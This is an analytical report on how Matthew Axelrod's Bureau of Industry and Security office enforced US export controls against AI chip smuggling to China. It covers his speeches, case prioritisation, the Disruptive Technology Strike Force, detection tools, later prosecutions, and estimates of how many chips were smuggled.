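# Matthew Axelrod on enforcing US export controls against the diversion of AI chips to China

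## Who Axelrod is and what he said about AI chips

Matthew Axelrod is an American lawyer who led enforcement of US export controls from December 2021 to January 2025, as Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Enforcement. Export controls are rules about which goods, software and technical know-how may leave a country and who may receive them. In October 2022, the United States began using them to keep the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence out of China. Companies train and run large AI models on these chips, most of which the American company Nvidia designs, and a smuggling trade in them has since developed. In March 2026, according to Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026), the Justice Department charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia AI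 chips to China. Diversion means moving a controlled item to a user, use or country that the export rules do not allow.

### The office and its powers

Axelrod worked at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, an interview with the official who headed BIS under President Biden, describes the bureau as little known until the chip controls made it one of Nvidia's main regulators.

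BIS has two branches. Export Administration, which Thea Kendler led in these years, drafts the rules and handles export licence applications. Export Enforcement, which Axelrod led, looks for people who break the rules. According to his profile at Gibson Dunn, the law firm where he now works, his team had over 200 special agents, analysts and compliance specialists. He had spent more than thirteen years at the Justice Department, first trying cases as a federal prosecutor in southern Florida and later advising the Attorney General and the Deputy Attorney General.

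Axelrod left office in January 2025, and his move to Gibson Dunn became public in late February. That same week, a Reuters story in Air Freight News reported his prediction that large companies would soon face heavy fines for offences such as illegal shipments to China. He co-chairs the firm's practice that advises and defends companies in sanctions and export cases, so since the move he has spoken as a lawyer whose potential clients include the kind of company he used to fine.

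The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave his office its powers. His agents could investigate, and Commerce's lawyers could bring administrative cases, which end in a fine or a ban on exporting. Only Justice Department prosecutors could bring criminal charges. When a violation looked imminent, Axelrod could sign a temporary denial order, which quickly cuts a party off from US exports.

His analysts also supplied most of the names for the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign parties to whom nobody may send controlled US items without a licence. Other agencies can nominate parties, and officials from several departments decide together whom to list. In his *Statement of Matthew S. Axelrod* (2023) to the Senate Banking Committee, Axelrod called the list a licensing tool, not an enforcement tool, though he regularly counted additions to it among his team's results. The list had nearly 600 Chinese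 parties in June 2022, according to a speech published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), and nearly 800 in December 2023, according to his *Statement of Matthew S. Axelrod* (2023) to a House subcommittee.

His main tool abroad was the end-use check, a physical inspection to verify that an exported item is where the exporter said it would be and is being used as declared. Officers stationed overseas carry out these checks, and teams from the United States cover countries without an officer. The checks depend on the host government's cooperation, which had been lacking in China.

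### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

BIS issued the first rules on 7 October 2022. Under their main test, a chip needed a licence for export to China if it reached two thresholds. The first was a computing power score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of operations the chip can do each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. This speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips wired together.

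Nvidia's A100, then one of the main chips used for AI, does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. It exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so the rules covered it. They also covered its faster successor, the H100.

The package had wider aims than AI chips, and Axelrod set them out the following month in a speech that BIS published as *Remarks as Prepared for Delivery by Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement* (2022). The rules were meant to limit China's access to advanced chips of a kind already used in AI applications tied to military modernisation or human rights abuses. They were also meant to keep US technology out of China's supercomputer programme and deny Chinese factories the American equipment they could use to make advanced chips themselves. The departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State would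 review each licence application under a presumption of denial, refusing it unless the applicant could show a good reason for an exception.

The first test was weak because a chip had to reach both thresholds to be restricted. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the computing power of the A100 and a data rate of 400 gigabytes per second, and then the H800, a similar variant of the H100. These sales were legal, and they gave Chinese developers chips almost as useful as the ones BIS had meant to withhold.

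BIS rewrote the test on 17 October 2023 and dropped the data rate from it. A chip now needed a licence if its computing score reached 4,800, or if the score reached 1,600 and the chip had at least 5.92 points per square millimetre of silicon. The density condition was meant to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. BIS also placed controls on a further band of somewhat weaker chips. It extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, and to any company headquartered in China, wherever that company took delivery.

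Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told reporters that the new rules would "further shut off pathways to evade our restrictions" (The Washington Times, 2023). On the same day, BIS announced 13 additions to the Entity List (*Entity List Additions*, 2023), including developers of advanced computing chips, according to the law firm Kelley Drye (*Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*). Another law firm, Wiley, wrote in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting Chinas Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) that the new rules were the second big expansion of the controls in two years and that such revisions might become regular.

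The October 2023 rules made the job harder for Axelrod's agents in one respect. Under the 2022 rules, they mainly had to determine whether chips would end up in China. Now they also had to check who owned the buyer, because a sale to a Chinese company's data centre in a third country could itself be a violation.

The rules have since loosened in part. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, an improved H100, to approved customers in China. In January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a computing score below 21,000 and memory speed under a set limit, and the H200 meets both conditions. Exporters still need a licence, so shipping H200s to China without one remains an offence. According to *AI Chip Smuggling*, a briefing from the British security institute BISI, on 26 March 2026 the Chip Security Act won approval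 for a vote of the full House. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary verify where exported chips are. Everything Axelrod said in office predates these changes, and at that time BIS presumed it would deny licences to sell these chips to China.

### The public record, 2022 to 2024

Axelrod treated public speaking as part of the job. By his own count, his talk on 9 December 2024 to the Practising Law Institute, which trains lawyers, was his eighteenth formal speech in office. He spoke mostly to exporters and their lawyers, and most of what he said applied to every controlled good, from drone parts to aircraft.

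Axelrod first spoke at BIS's Update conference, the bureau's regular gathering for exporters, on 30 June 2022, before there were any AI chip rules to enforce. He discussed AI that Chinese organisations already had and were misusing. One reason he gave for putting Chinese parties on the Entity List was that AI applications had helped the police subjugate Uyghur Muslims in Xinjiang. He also announced that the bureau's Phoenix location would become a full field office because chip factories were being built in the region.

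Axelrod's November 2022 speech to a conference of the Society for International Affairs contains the fullest account of the chip rules in any of his prepared texts. He began with Edwin Link, who invented the flight simulator in 1927. American exporters sold Link's devices to Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union before the Second World War, and Axelrod went on to present them as a forerunner of "the next generation AI chip". He was much less specific about enforcement. He said his team would use classified and open-source reporting, partnerships with companies, administrative and criminal investigations, and end-use checks, the same tools it used for other goods. The one new measure he described was a policy, announced on the same day as the chip rules, for dealing with foreign governments that stalled end-use checks.

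Axelrod said less about AI chips to Congress than he had to the exporters. In his written statement to the Senate Banking Committee for a hearing on countering China on 31 May 2023, he mentioned the October 2022 rules only once, to give the date of the same policy on end-use checks. His Chinese examples included hard disk drives for the telecoms company Huawei, aeronautics software for a Beijing university, and inflatable raiding craft for the Chinese navy. The example closest to AI chips was a Californian distributor that had tried to export chemicals for making semiconductors. The senators did not press him on the subject either. In *Countering China* (2023), a summary of the hearing by the securities-industry association SIFMA, Kendler spoke about restricting China's AI and supercomputing and took the question about technology licences for Huawei. The trade newsletter WTTL, in *Senate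 Banking Committee Grills Enforcement Leadership*, recorded a question to Axelrod from Senator Raphael Warnock about fear among researchers of Chinese descent.

Axelrod testified at a House hearing on 12 December 2023, eight weeks after the second set of chip rules was issued. His nine-page written statement had dated entries for many of his office's measures that year but mentioned neither set of rules. It included semiconductors in a list with marine engines and satellite prototypes. WTTL's *House Panel Grills BIS Leaders* reports that members, rather than asking about chips, wanted to know why BIS had taken a forensic institute of China's Ministry of Public Security off the Entity List. The institute had been listed since 2020 for complicity in abuses in Xinjiang. Axelrod defended the decision as necessary to get Chinese help against the chemicals traffickers use to make fentanyl.

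Between the two hearings, he spoke about AI as a technology to protect. He opened a speech on 21 June 2023, *Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement Matthew S. Axelrod Remarks* (2023), by describing a visit to the site in Arizona where the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was building a factory for advanced chips. He then listed AI with quantum computing and hypersonic weapons as "disruptive" technologies that could change the balance of power. He explained the danger of quantum computers, which might one day break all existing encryption, but did not explain the danger of AI. He used nearly the same passage on 26 July, in *Remarks as Prepared for Delivery by Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement* (2023). He did not mention the limits on selling AI chips to China in either speech.

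His interviews and panel appearances are harder to judge, because only notices or short reports of most of them have been published. The Lawfare Podcast released a conversation with him, *Assistant Secretary Matt Axelrod on Enforcing Export Controls* (2023), exactly a month after the second set of rules. Its hosts, Scott Anderson and Brandon Van Grack, asked about cooperation with industry and foreign governments and about new enforcement strategies. On 30 January 2024 he gave his priorities for the year at an event held by the law firm Baker McKenzie. WTTL's *BIS Outlines Export Enforcement Priorities* (2024) lists cases from the Disruptive Technology Strike Force (a joint effort with the Justice Department), large settlements with companies, and closer work with allies, but does not mention AI chips.

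His second speech to the Update conference, *Remarks as Prepared for Delivery by Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement* (2024), on 28 March 2024, was mainly about Russia and compliance in general. He mentioned AI twice, as his example of a technology that the Strike Force protects and in discussing the indictment of a Chinese national for allegedly trying to steal hundreds of confidential files from Google. That case concerned trade secrets and involved no chip shipments.

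On 8 May 2024, Axelrod spoke to the chip industry at the Semiconductor Summit in Los Angeles. The short speech, *Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement Matthew S. Axelrod Delivers Remarks* (2024), is his most direct statement on enforcing the limits on advanced chips. "No technology is a higher priority for us than semiconductors", he said. He said the United States strictly controlled China's ability to obtain the most advanced chips and would not let the Chinese government use them to modernise its military or enable human rights abuses. He added that his agents were working with other federal agencies to detect and punish violations. He did not use the words "artificial intelligence", but his description fits little besides the chips covered by the 2022 and 2023 rules.

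But nearly all the detail in that speech was about Russia, and Axelrod gave no list, case or figure for AI chips and China. He described a laboratory in Kyiv where Ukrainian analysts take apart downed missiles and find Western electronics. He cited the guilty plea of a Brooklyn resident who helped ship a quarter of a million dollars' worth of components to companies affiliated with the Russian military. He had also sent American manufacturers and distributors a list of over 600 foreign parties that kept supplying Russia, and asked them to stop selling to those parties.

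"Semiconductors" covers two different problems. Russia's weapons makers want ordinary parts, and in November 2022 Axelrod cited reports that the Russian military was taking chips out of dishwashers and refrigerators. The AI chips withheld from China come in few types, are very expensive and are mostly designed by one company. A method that works for ordinary parts may not work for AI chips, and the summit speech is weak evidence that his office had a method designed for them.

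Axelrod said little more on the subject in his last months in office. At an event on 31 October 2024, days before the presidential election, he predicted that enforcement would keep rising whoever won, which Export Compliance Daily (2024) quoted him calling "a straight-line trajectory". In his Practising Law Institute speech that December, *Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement Matthew S. Axelrod Delivers Remarks* (2024), he said that the Strike Force's work had led to more than 20 nominations to the Entity List of parties in China's AI and quantum programmes. He also cited penalties and pleas over semiconductor materials and manufacturing equipment. He used the phrase "AI chips" only once, when paraphrasing Raimondo's warning that in the wrong hands they could be as deadly as any weapon.

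In these seven speeches and two written statements, Axelrod did not describe a single case of AI chips diverted to China. This must be partly because the split within BIS left the chip rules to Kendler, but timing probably mattered more. In October 2023, the think tank CNAS (2023) published a best guess that smugglers would bring only hundreds of controlled AI chips into China that year, or plausibly the low thousands. Enforcement officials talk in public about cases that prosecutors have already charged, and charges can come years after a shipment, so his silence is poor evidence about what his agents were investigating.

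## Choosing which cases to investigate

Axelrod's office was too small to look at most of the exports it policed. In his December 2024 speech to the Practising Law Institute, Axelrod said there had been more than 32 million exports of dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses) in 2021, the year he arrived. He had about 150 agents and 40 analysts to find the illegal ones.

There were about 213,000 exports a year for each agent, or roughly 850 every working day, and 800,000 a year for each analyst. Axelrod had 11 officers in nine places abroad. According to Export Compliance Daily, he said at an event in September 2024 that BIS had no officer in South America and sometimes flew agents there from the United States to carry out checks.

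Axelrod concluded that investigations alone could not protect US technology, and that each one his office opened meant giving up another. He called this "a zero-sum game". For example, an agent who spends a year investigating a parts dealer in Brooklyn has no time that year to investigate a server reseller in Singapore.

Searching for AI chips is easier than the figure of 32 million suggests, because only a few products need watching. But following up a suspicious sale still takes an agent's time, and the shortage of agents affected AI chip cases as much as any others.

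### Ranking items, buyers and uses

In November 2022, Axelrod told exporters that law enforcement agencies had long counted arrests, convictions and prison terms because those are easy to track. He wanted to know whether his staff were spending their time on the most important threats, and he described three criteria for judging that.

The first criterion was the item. His staff worked with licensing officers from four departments to identify the controlled technologies that could most help a rival's military overtake the US military. They added "chokepoint" technologies, which hostile countries depend on the United States to supply. The second criterion was the end user, above all military, intelligence and security organisations in countries such as China, Russia and Iran. The third was the end use, such as nuclear weapons, missiles or human rights abuses.

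His office then reviewed its leads and cases and recorded which ones met at least one of the criteria. In October 2023 Axelrod announced a change to managers' annual performance plans. He told a House subcommittee that December that every manager's plan would now include how closely the field office's investigations, or the analysts' leads, matched the priorities (Axelrod 2023).

A year later he said the approach was working. He reported that the share of cases involving a priority item, user or use had risen from 70% to more than 85%, and that the share for leads was over 95%.

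These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose an office has 100 open cases and 70 of them match its priorities. If it closes 18 of the other 30, the share rises to 70 out of 82, or 85%, with no new priority cases. Closing cases would still free agents for better work, which was part of the aim. But Axelrod gave no totals, so outsiders can't tell how much of the rise came from new cases.

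The categories are also very broad. A shipment of Nvidia H100s to a Chinese military laboratory would count, but so would a box of ordinary microelectronics for a Russian drone factory, so an office that worked only on Russia could have scored 100%. The law firm Steptoe noted that the scope of "disruptive technologies", one of the groups of items on the priority list, is not clearly defined. Axelrod widened it further in June 2023, when he said he also cared about uncontrolled parts if a quantum computer needed them to run. He did not publish a separate count for AI chips, so the rise from 70% to 85% could have happened with more work on them, less work or none.

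The percentages also do not measure results. Axelrod said in 2022 he was still looking for the best way to measure his office's impact. In December 2024 he was again citing record numbers of convictions and months of imprisonment, the kind of count he had hoped to get beyond.

### The Disruptive Technology Strike Force

Axelrod applied the same thinking to criminal cases through the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which he co-led with Matthew Olsen, the head of the Justice Department's National Security Division. The strike force was launched on 16 February 2023, according to both Axelrod's testimony to the House and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Disruptive Technology Strike Force Efforts in First Year* (2024). His December 2024 text gives the date as February 2022, which must be a slip.

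The Strike Force began with 14 local teams and later grew to 17. Each team has a federal prosecutor and agents from BIS, the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations. The Pentagon's criminal investigators joined the Strike Force within its first year. Analysts in Washington send the teams leads drawn from public, commercial and classified information. A team can seek criminal charges or use Commerce's powers, such as fines and temporary denial orders.

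By Axelrod's account, the Strike Force mainly affected the order in which federal prosecutors took up cases. Export cases compete with prosecutors' other work. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Recent Export Control Enforcement Actions 'Just the Beginning,' BIS Official Says* (2023), he said the Strike Force told prosecutors which cases to move to "the top of the pile". He also said the government had been working on the first group of cases long before the Strike Force existed.

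The number of cases therefore needs careful interpretation. The Strike Force announced five cases in May 2023 and had 14 after its first year. Axelrod reported 16 indictments in May 2024 and 25 cases that December, and BIS counted 26 by the end of the year. He called the 25 a 50% increase over the previous two years, which implies an increase of about eight from about 17. Prosecutors might have brought some of those eight anyway, only later.

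Of the 14 cases in the first year, seven concerned Russia, four China and three Iran. The table groups the main China cases Axelrod cited in 2023 and 2024 by what the defendants took or sent. Some of these cases came from outside the Strike Force.

| What was taken or sent | Case | Result by December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | AI files from Google | Arrest and indictment |
| Trade secrets | Source code for Apple's self-driving car technology | Charges; the defendant had left for China |
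| Trade secrets | Source code for measuring software used in car manufacturing | Arrest |
| Trade secrets | Blueprints for missile-detection technology | Arrest |
| Software | Aeronautics programs sent to Beihang University in Beijing | Guilty plea, 20 months in prison |
| Chip-making equipment | A machine sent to a company with ties to the Chinese military | Guilty plea |
| Semiconductor wafers | $17 million worth, sent by GlobalFoundries to a company on the Entity List | $500,000 penalty |
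| Components | Accelerometers, which measure changes in motion, sought by a Belgian dealer | Charges and arrest in Belgium |
| Components | Low-level items sent by TE Connectivity to parties tied to military programmes | $5.8 million penalty |
| Hard disk drives | Seagate's sales to Huawei | $300 million penalty |

None of these cases was about smuggled AI chips. The Google case is the closest in subject, but the defendant allegedly took files rather than chips. The GlobalFoundries case involved the most similar product, wafers, which are the silicon discs on which factories make chips. But BIS described the offence as selling to a listed company and did not mention AI.

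Axelrod's claim that the Strike Force nominated over 20 parties from China's AI and quantum programmes to the Entity List is also doubtful. His own office's review of 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Enforcement*, described 22 nominations and gave only quantum technology as the reason. If these are the same parties, AI may have played little part in the listings.

### What changed under David Peters

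In written testimony to a House subcommittee on 24 February 2026, Axelrod's successor, David Peters, pointed first to recent indictments in Texas and Florida over the smuggling of advanced AI chips (Peters, 2026). "Simply put, yes, there is chip smuggling, it is going on", he said under questioning, according to the news agency IANS, and he called stopping diversion "the priority for us in export enforcement".

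This was a clearer ranking than any Axelrod gave in his prepared texts. He put semiconductors first, but he used the word for Russian missile parts as well as AI chips. Some of the difference came from the audience. The subcommittee's chairman opened the 2026 hearing by talking about an AI arms race with China, and a member asked Peters directly about smuggling, whereas members had asked Axelrod about other things in 2023.

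The largest penalties that Peters listed also concerned products other than AI chips. Cadence Design Systems paid $95 million over exports of chip-design technology, and Applied Materials paid $252 million over exports of chip-making equipment. These cases resemble the ones in the table above, but on a much larger scale.

Peters complained, in nearly the same words as Axelrod, that resources were "spread thin". Export Enforcement received $87 million in the 2025 fiscal year, and the Trump administration requested about $194 million for 2026, an increase of 123%. Axios reported that the request for BIS as a whole was meant to pay for nearly 200 enforcement agents and to raise the number of officers overseas from 12 to 30.

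Congress provided much less. The enforcement budget for 2026 was $122 million, according to July testimony by the head of BIS (Kessler, 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). That was about 40% more than the year before. Kessler asked for $301 million for 2027, enough to increase positions from 299 to 669 and enforcement officials overseas from 25 to 65. He said his staff had more cases and leads than they could handle, and that the unit ought to be "orders of magnitude larger".

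Axelrod, by then in private practice, said of the hiring that "more agents means more investigations, which ultimately means more enforcement actions" (Gibson Dunn, *Matt Axelrod Speaks to GIR About BIS Hiring Spree*, 2026). That seems right, but BIS would still have to choose which cases to investigate. If all 669 positions were filled and exports were at their 2021 level, there would be about 48,000 exports a year for each position.

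BIS also faces constraints other than money. At the July hearing, according to Legis1 (2026), members of both parties complained that BIS had not added anyone to the Entity List for eight months, which critics attributed to trade diplomacy with Beijing. Nominations from Axelrod's office led to more than 465 additions in 2023 and more than 340 in 2024, counting all countries.

### Russia's claim on agents' time

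Axelrod may have had no AI chip case to describe because agents were working on Russia cases instead. He had been in the job for two months when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In January 2023 he said that the previous year had "required intense work on Russia", though he added that Russia was not the only priority. In its review of 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security listed eight indictments of 14 people for supplying the Russian military and security services. If enforcement is a zero-sum game, as Axelrod said, those cases displaced others.

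Cases involving Russia also had better leads, because Ukrainian analysts could identify the parts in downed missiles. In his House statement, Axelrod said that some of the electronics in one Brooklyn case had the same make, model and part number as components found in captured Russian equipment. AI chips that reach a Chinese data centre stay there, and foreign partners are unlikely to hand them to American agents. The greater focus on Russia therefore need not mean that Axelrod ranked China lower. In May 2023 he said that China was "right at the top of our priority list" and that many investigations were under way.

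The other possibility is that chip cases had begun but were not ready. BIS had controlled these chips only since October 2022, and smuggling seems to have been small in scale at first. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) cites reporting by six news outlets that together suggests tens or hundreds of thousands of chips were smuggled in 2024, Axelrod's last full year. Export cases can take a long time to reach court. One of the Strike Force's first five cases involved a scheme to supply graphite to Iran that had begun by March 2019, and prosecutors unsealed the charges in May 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Five Cases* (2023).

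Export-control cases can move quickly. In March 2023, agents arrested two Kansas men over a scheme that included shipping aviation parts to Russia after it invaded Ukraine. Barely a year had passed since the latest alleged offences. At that pace, charges over chips smuggled in 2023 could have come before Axelrod left office. But the Kansas men ran an American company, which made them easier to reach than a buyer working through firms in Asia.

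Although delay is a good explanation for the lack of prosecutions, it does not explain the lack of quicker measures well. To slow the flow of parts to Russia, Axelrod's office sent American companies more than 40 letters naming risky customers and put 16 addresses used by shell companies on the Entity List, neither of which required a conviction. His office's review of 2024 has a section on such measures against Russia but none on AI chips. BIS may have warned chip companies privately, or may not yet have known whom to name.

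Slow investigations probably explain most of the missing prosecutions, and the demands of the war explain why the new methods were built for Russia. A December 2024 report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the controls had fallen short against both Russia and China, so the attention given to Russia had not solved the problem there either. Axelrod's office was already recording which cases involved priority technologies and users. It could have shown how it divided its time by publishing a yearly count of open cases on advanced chips and China, but he published only the combined percentage.

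## Detecting diversion through third countries, shell companies and cloud services

Export Enforcement had to find leads before it could rank them, and illegal sales of AI chips were hard to tell from legal ones. Until November 2026, a company could send Nvidia's best chips to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand without a licence, as long as the buyer was not a Chinese company and the seller had no reason to think the chips would end up in China. A smuggler therefore needed a customer that appeared to be from outside China.

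Axelrod described several tools for finding such customers. He built most of them for other goods, especially the electronics in Russian weapons. Three prosecutions announced after he left office can be used to test the tools on AI chips, because each covers conduct that allegedly began during his tenure.

The first case, in Florida, is described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Three weeks later, the department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* disclosed Operation Gatekeeper, a Texas investigation. In March 2026, the department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced the Super Micro indictment.

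| Case | Goods | Alleged route | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 400 A100s, October 2024 to January 2025; agents stopped two later exports | Front company in Tampa, then Malaysia and Thailand | Four people charged |
| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s exported or nearly exported, October 2024 to May 2025 | Stand-in buyers and US warehouses, with false shipping papers | One man and his company pleaded guilty; two others charged |
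| Super Micro | $2.5 billion of servers bought in 2024 and 2025, of which at least $510 million went to China in a few weeks of 2025 | Taiwan, then a company in Southeast Asia | One guilty plea; two others charged |

### Third countries

Axelrod's main tool against transshipment, or shipping goods through a third country to their real destination, was the end-use check. He told a House subcommittee in December 2023 that his officers used these checks to counter Russian and Iranian evasion through third countries and to monitor exports to China, whether direct or through another country. He was referring to all controlled goods, not only AI chips.

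By Axelrod's account, the Chinese government had not allowed an end-use check in China in over two years. His memorandum of 7 October 2022 set two deadlines, and a government that misses them can hurt its own companies. When BIS asks a foreign government to arrange a check, the government has 60 days to make it possible. If it doesn't, BIS may put the company it wanted to visit on the Unverified List, which names foreign parties that BIS has been unable to confirm are honest buyers. If another 60 days pass without a completed check, BIS may put the company on the Entity List.

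BIS completed over 130 checks in China the following year and cleared its backlog. Axelrod credited the policy, and the timing supports his view. But China also dropped its Covid restrictions that winter, which must have made visits easier.

The improvement probably mattered little for AI chips. An end-use check starts from a declared export, and hardly anyone could lawfully declare an export of advanced AI chips to China while BIS applied a presumption of denial to licence applications. Inspectors would not have been sent to check smuggled chips in a Chinese data centre.

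The more useful checks were in the countries the chips passed through. Axelrod reported a record of over 1,500 checks in more than 60 countries in one year, but he did not say how many were in Southeast Asia or how many concerned chips. That is about one check for every 21,000 of the 32 million exports in 2021, though most of those exports needed no licence and carried little risk. The same 1,500 checks would cover nearly 4% of the roughly 40,000 licence applications BIS receives each year, but most AI chips bound for Malaysia or Singapore did not need a licence.

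Few companies buy AI servers by the thousand, so an office that can make 1,500 checks a year could visit most of the large buyers in Southeast Asia if it knew who they were and gave them priority.

Axelrod also stationed new officers in Taiwan and Finland, and he set up groups for sharing enforcement information with the G7, with Japan and South Korea, and with Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The partners he listed in December 2024 did not include Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand, all of which appear in the AI chip cases. According to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend Man Pleads Guilty to Smuggling AI Chips to China*, one shipment in the Operation Gatekeeper case went to Singapore in November 2024 and from there to Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China.

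In the Super Micro case, inspectors went to the right place, but the defendants had allegedly prepared replica servers to deceive them. According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers as if for its own use and received them through Taiwan. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The defendants allegedly filled the company's rented storage with thousands of non-working replicas before the manufacturer's audit in August 2025. They allegedly later set out some of the same replicas, with labels and serial numbers attached, for a Commerce Department inspection.

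It is unclear from the charges whether the replicas fooled the government's inspectors. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's computing power, reports in its estimate of chip smuggling, *Diversion and resale* (2026), that BIS put a hold on shipments to the company long before the indictment became public, so officials had become suspicious at some point. But an end-use check comes after the export, and the servers worth $510 million had gone to China by mid-May 2025, months before anyone set up the replicas for inspection.

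One of the three defendants, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) reported that Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges. Prosecutors have not accused Super Micro itself, and they say the defendants deceived its compliance staff, among others.

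Counting boxes and serial numbers is a reasonable test for machine tools or aircraft parts, but it seems too weak for AI servers, given how much buyers in China will pay for real ones. Inspectors could insist on seeing the servers running, which would take more time and technical skill. Axelrod's published accounts of the checks give numbers and countries but do not describe what inspectors had to verify.

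### Shell companies

A shell company has little or no real business and is used to hide who is buying. Axelrod's team looked for signs of such companies in bank records. American banks must file a Suspicious Activity Report with the Treasury Department's financial crimes unit when they see a transaction that looks criminal, but they had no systematic way to mark a report as related to export controls. In June 2022, BIS and the Treasury gave banks a key term to include in reports about Russia so that BIS analysts could find them. A second term, introduced in November 2023, covers evasion anywhere, including China.

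| Date of Axelrod's statement | Reports reviewed | Reports acted on |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 (Russia only) | Over 500 | Nearly 20% |
| March 2024 | Over 700 | Over 100, about 14% |
| December 2024 | Over 1,400 | Over 160, about 11% |

"Acted on" means that a report produced a new lead, helped an existing case or supported an Entity List nomination. The number of reports acted on rose, but their share of the total fell by almost half. The newer term may have brought in weaker reports, or the analysts may not have caught up with the latest ones. Axelrod gave no separate figure for China, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the 160 concerned AI chips.

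The method suits AI chips because they are so expensive. In Operation Gatekeeper, the Houston company Hao Global and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, received more than $50 million in transfers that began in China. The Florida defendants allegedly received $3.89 million from China, and their front company, Janford Realtor, had never handled real estate. A bank could notice either pattern without knowing anything about chips. The Justice Department has not said whether a bank report started either investigation.

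Axelrod's other measures against shell companies targeted diversion to Russia. His office put 16 addresses in Hong Kong and Turkey on the Entity List, the first time BIS had listed addresses in this way. Hundreds of shell companies had used these addresses to divert more than $130 million in goods to Russia. Listing a single company does little good when its owner can soon register another, but listing an address also covers any new company that uses it.

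Those figures imply less than a million dollars of goods per company. In the Super Micro case, one company bought $2.5 billion worth, almost 20 times the trade of all 16 addresses combined. It had warehouses and passed for a real customer. Listing addresses might stop small dealers who ship AI chips through Hong Kong, but it would not have stopped a buyer like that until BIS knew what the buyer was doing. The Entity List also doesn't help much when the front company is in Tampa or Houston, because the list is for foreign parties and a sale inside the United States is not an export.

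In 2023 BIS began writing to American firms whose customers, according to customs records, were still exporting to Russia. In early 2024 it sent more than 20 firms a list of over 600 foreign parties, drawn from commercial databases of Russian imports. Axelrod said that campaigners, trade associations and chip companies had asked for more information of this kind.

Such a list is unreliable if the shipping records behind it are false. In Operation Gatekeeper, workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, and the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts. A search of trade records for AI chips would have missed them. But letters about AI servers would need to go to far fewer companies, and these sellers have information that a supplier of ordinary components lacks. The Super Micro indictment, as Epoch AI quotes it, describes a buyer without the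 capacity to store or use what it was ordering. A manufacturer can compare an order with the size of the customer's data centre. A letter that names doubtful buyers and asks server makers to make this comparison looks like the most promising of Axelrod's Russia measures to adapt.

Axelrod's newest tool was the Commerce Screening System, an automated system that BIS built with the National Security Agency. It went live in October 2024 and compares every foreign party named in a licence application with intelligence records. Staff had screened about 800 applications a year by hand. The system screened over 7,300 in its first two months and flagged more than 420 for closer review.

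Licence screening only works when someone applies for a licence. The Florida defendants allegedly never sought one, and Operation Gatekeeper's stand-in buyers claimed to be buying for customers who did not need one. Screening could catch a dishonest customer who buys from an honest exporter, but only if the exporter has to apply for a licence, and the rules did not require one for most of Southeast Asia.

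How investigators first learned of the three schemes is not public, but they interrupted two of them. In the Florida case, agents prevented the export of ten supercomputers containing H100s and a separate batch of 50 H200s. In Operation Gatekeeper, Commerce agents stopped 32 chips in Atlanta on 24 February 2025, about a month after Axelrod left, so that investigation had probably begun under him.

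### How many chips got through

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. For 2024, Axelrod's last full year in office, the central estimate is 169,000 chips of all types, with a range of 66,000 to 440,000.

The researchers estimated the total in two ways. They first added up the chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted or missing, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this to account for allegations that might be false and chips that might never have arrived, then scaled it up on the assumption that only about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. This gave a median of 530,000. For the second estimate, they multiplied the likely number of dealers in China's grey market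 by the number of chips each might sell, and got 700,000. The final figure combines the two, with more weight on the first. It is higher than the midpoint because both estimates have long upper tails.

The result rests on less evidence than the list of cases suggests. Two cases, Super Micro and a Singapore cloud company called Megaspeed, account for almost nine-tenths of the 282,000. The detection rate is a guess informed by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Estimates by CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk are of similar size, but all three estimates share parts of one model, so their agreement adds little support. Smuggling probably reached hundreds of thousands of chips, but it is much less certain whether those chips supplied about a fifth of China's computing power or more than half.

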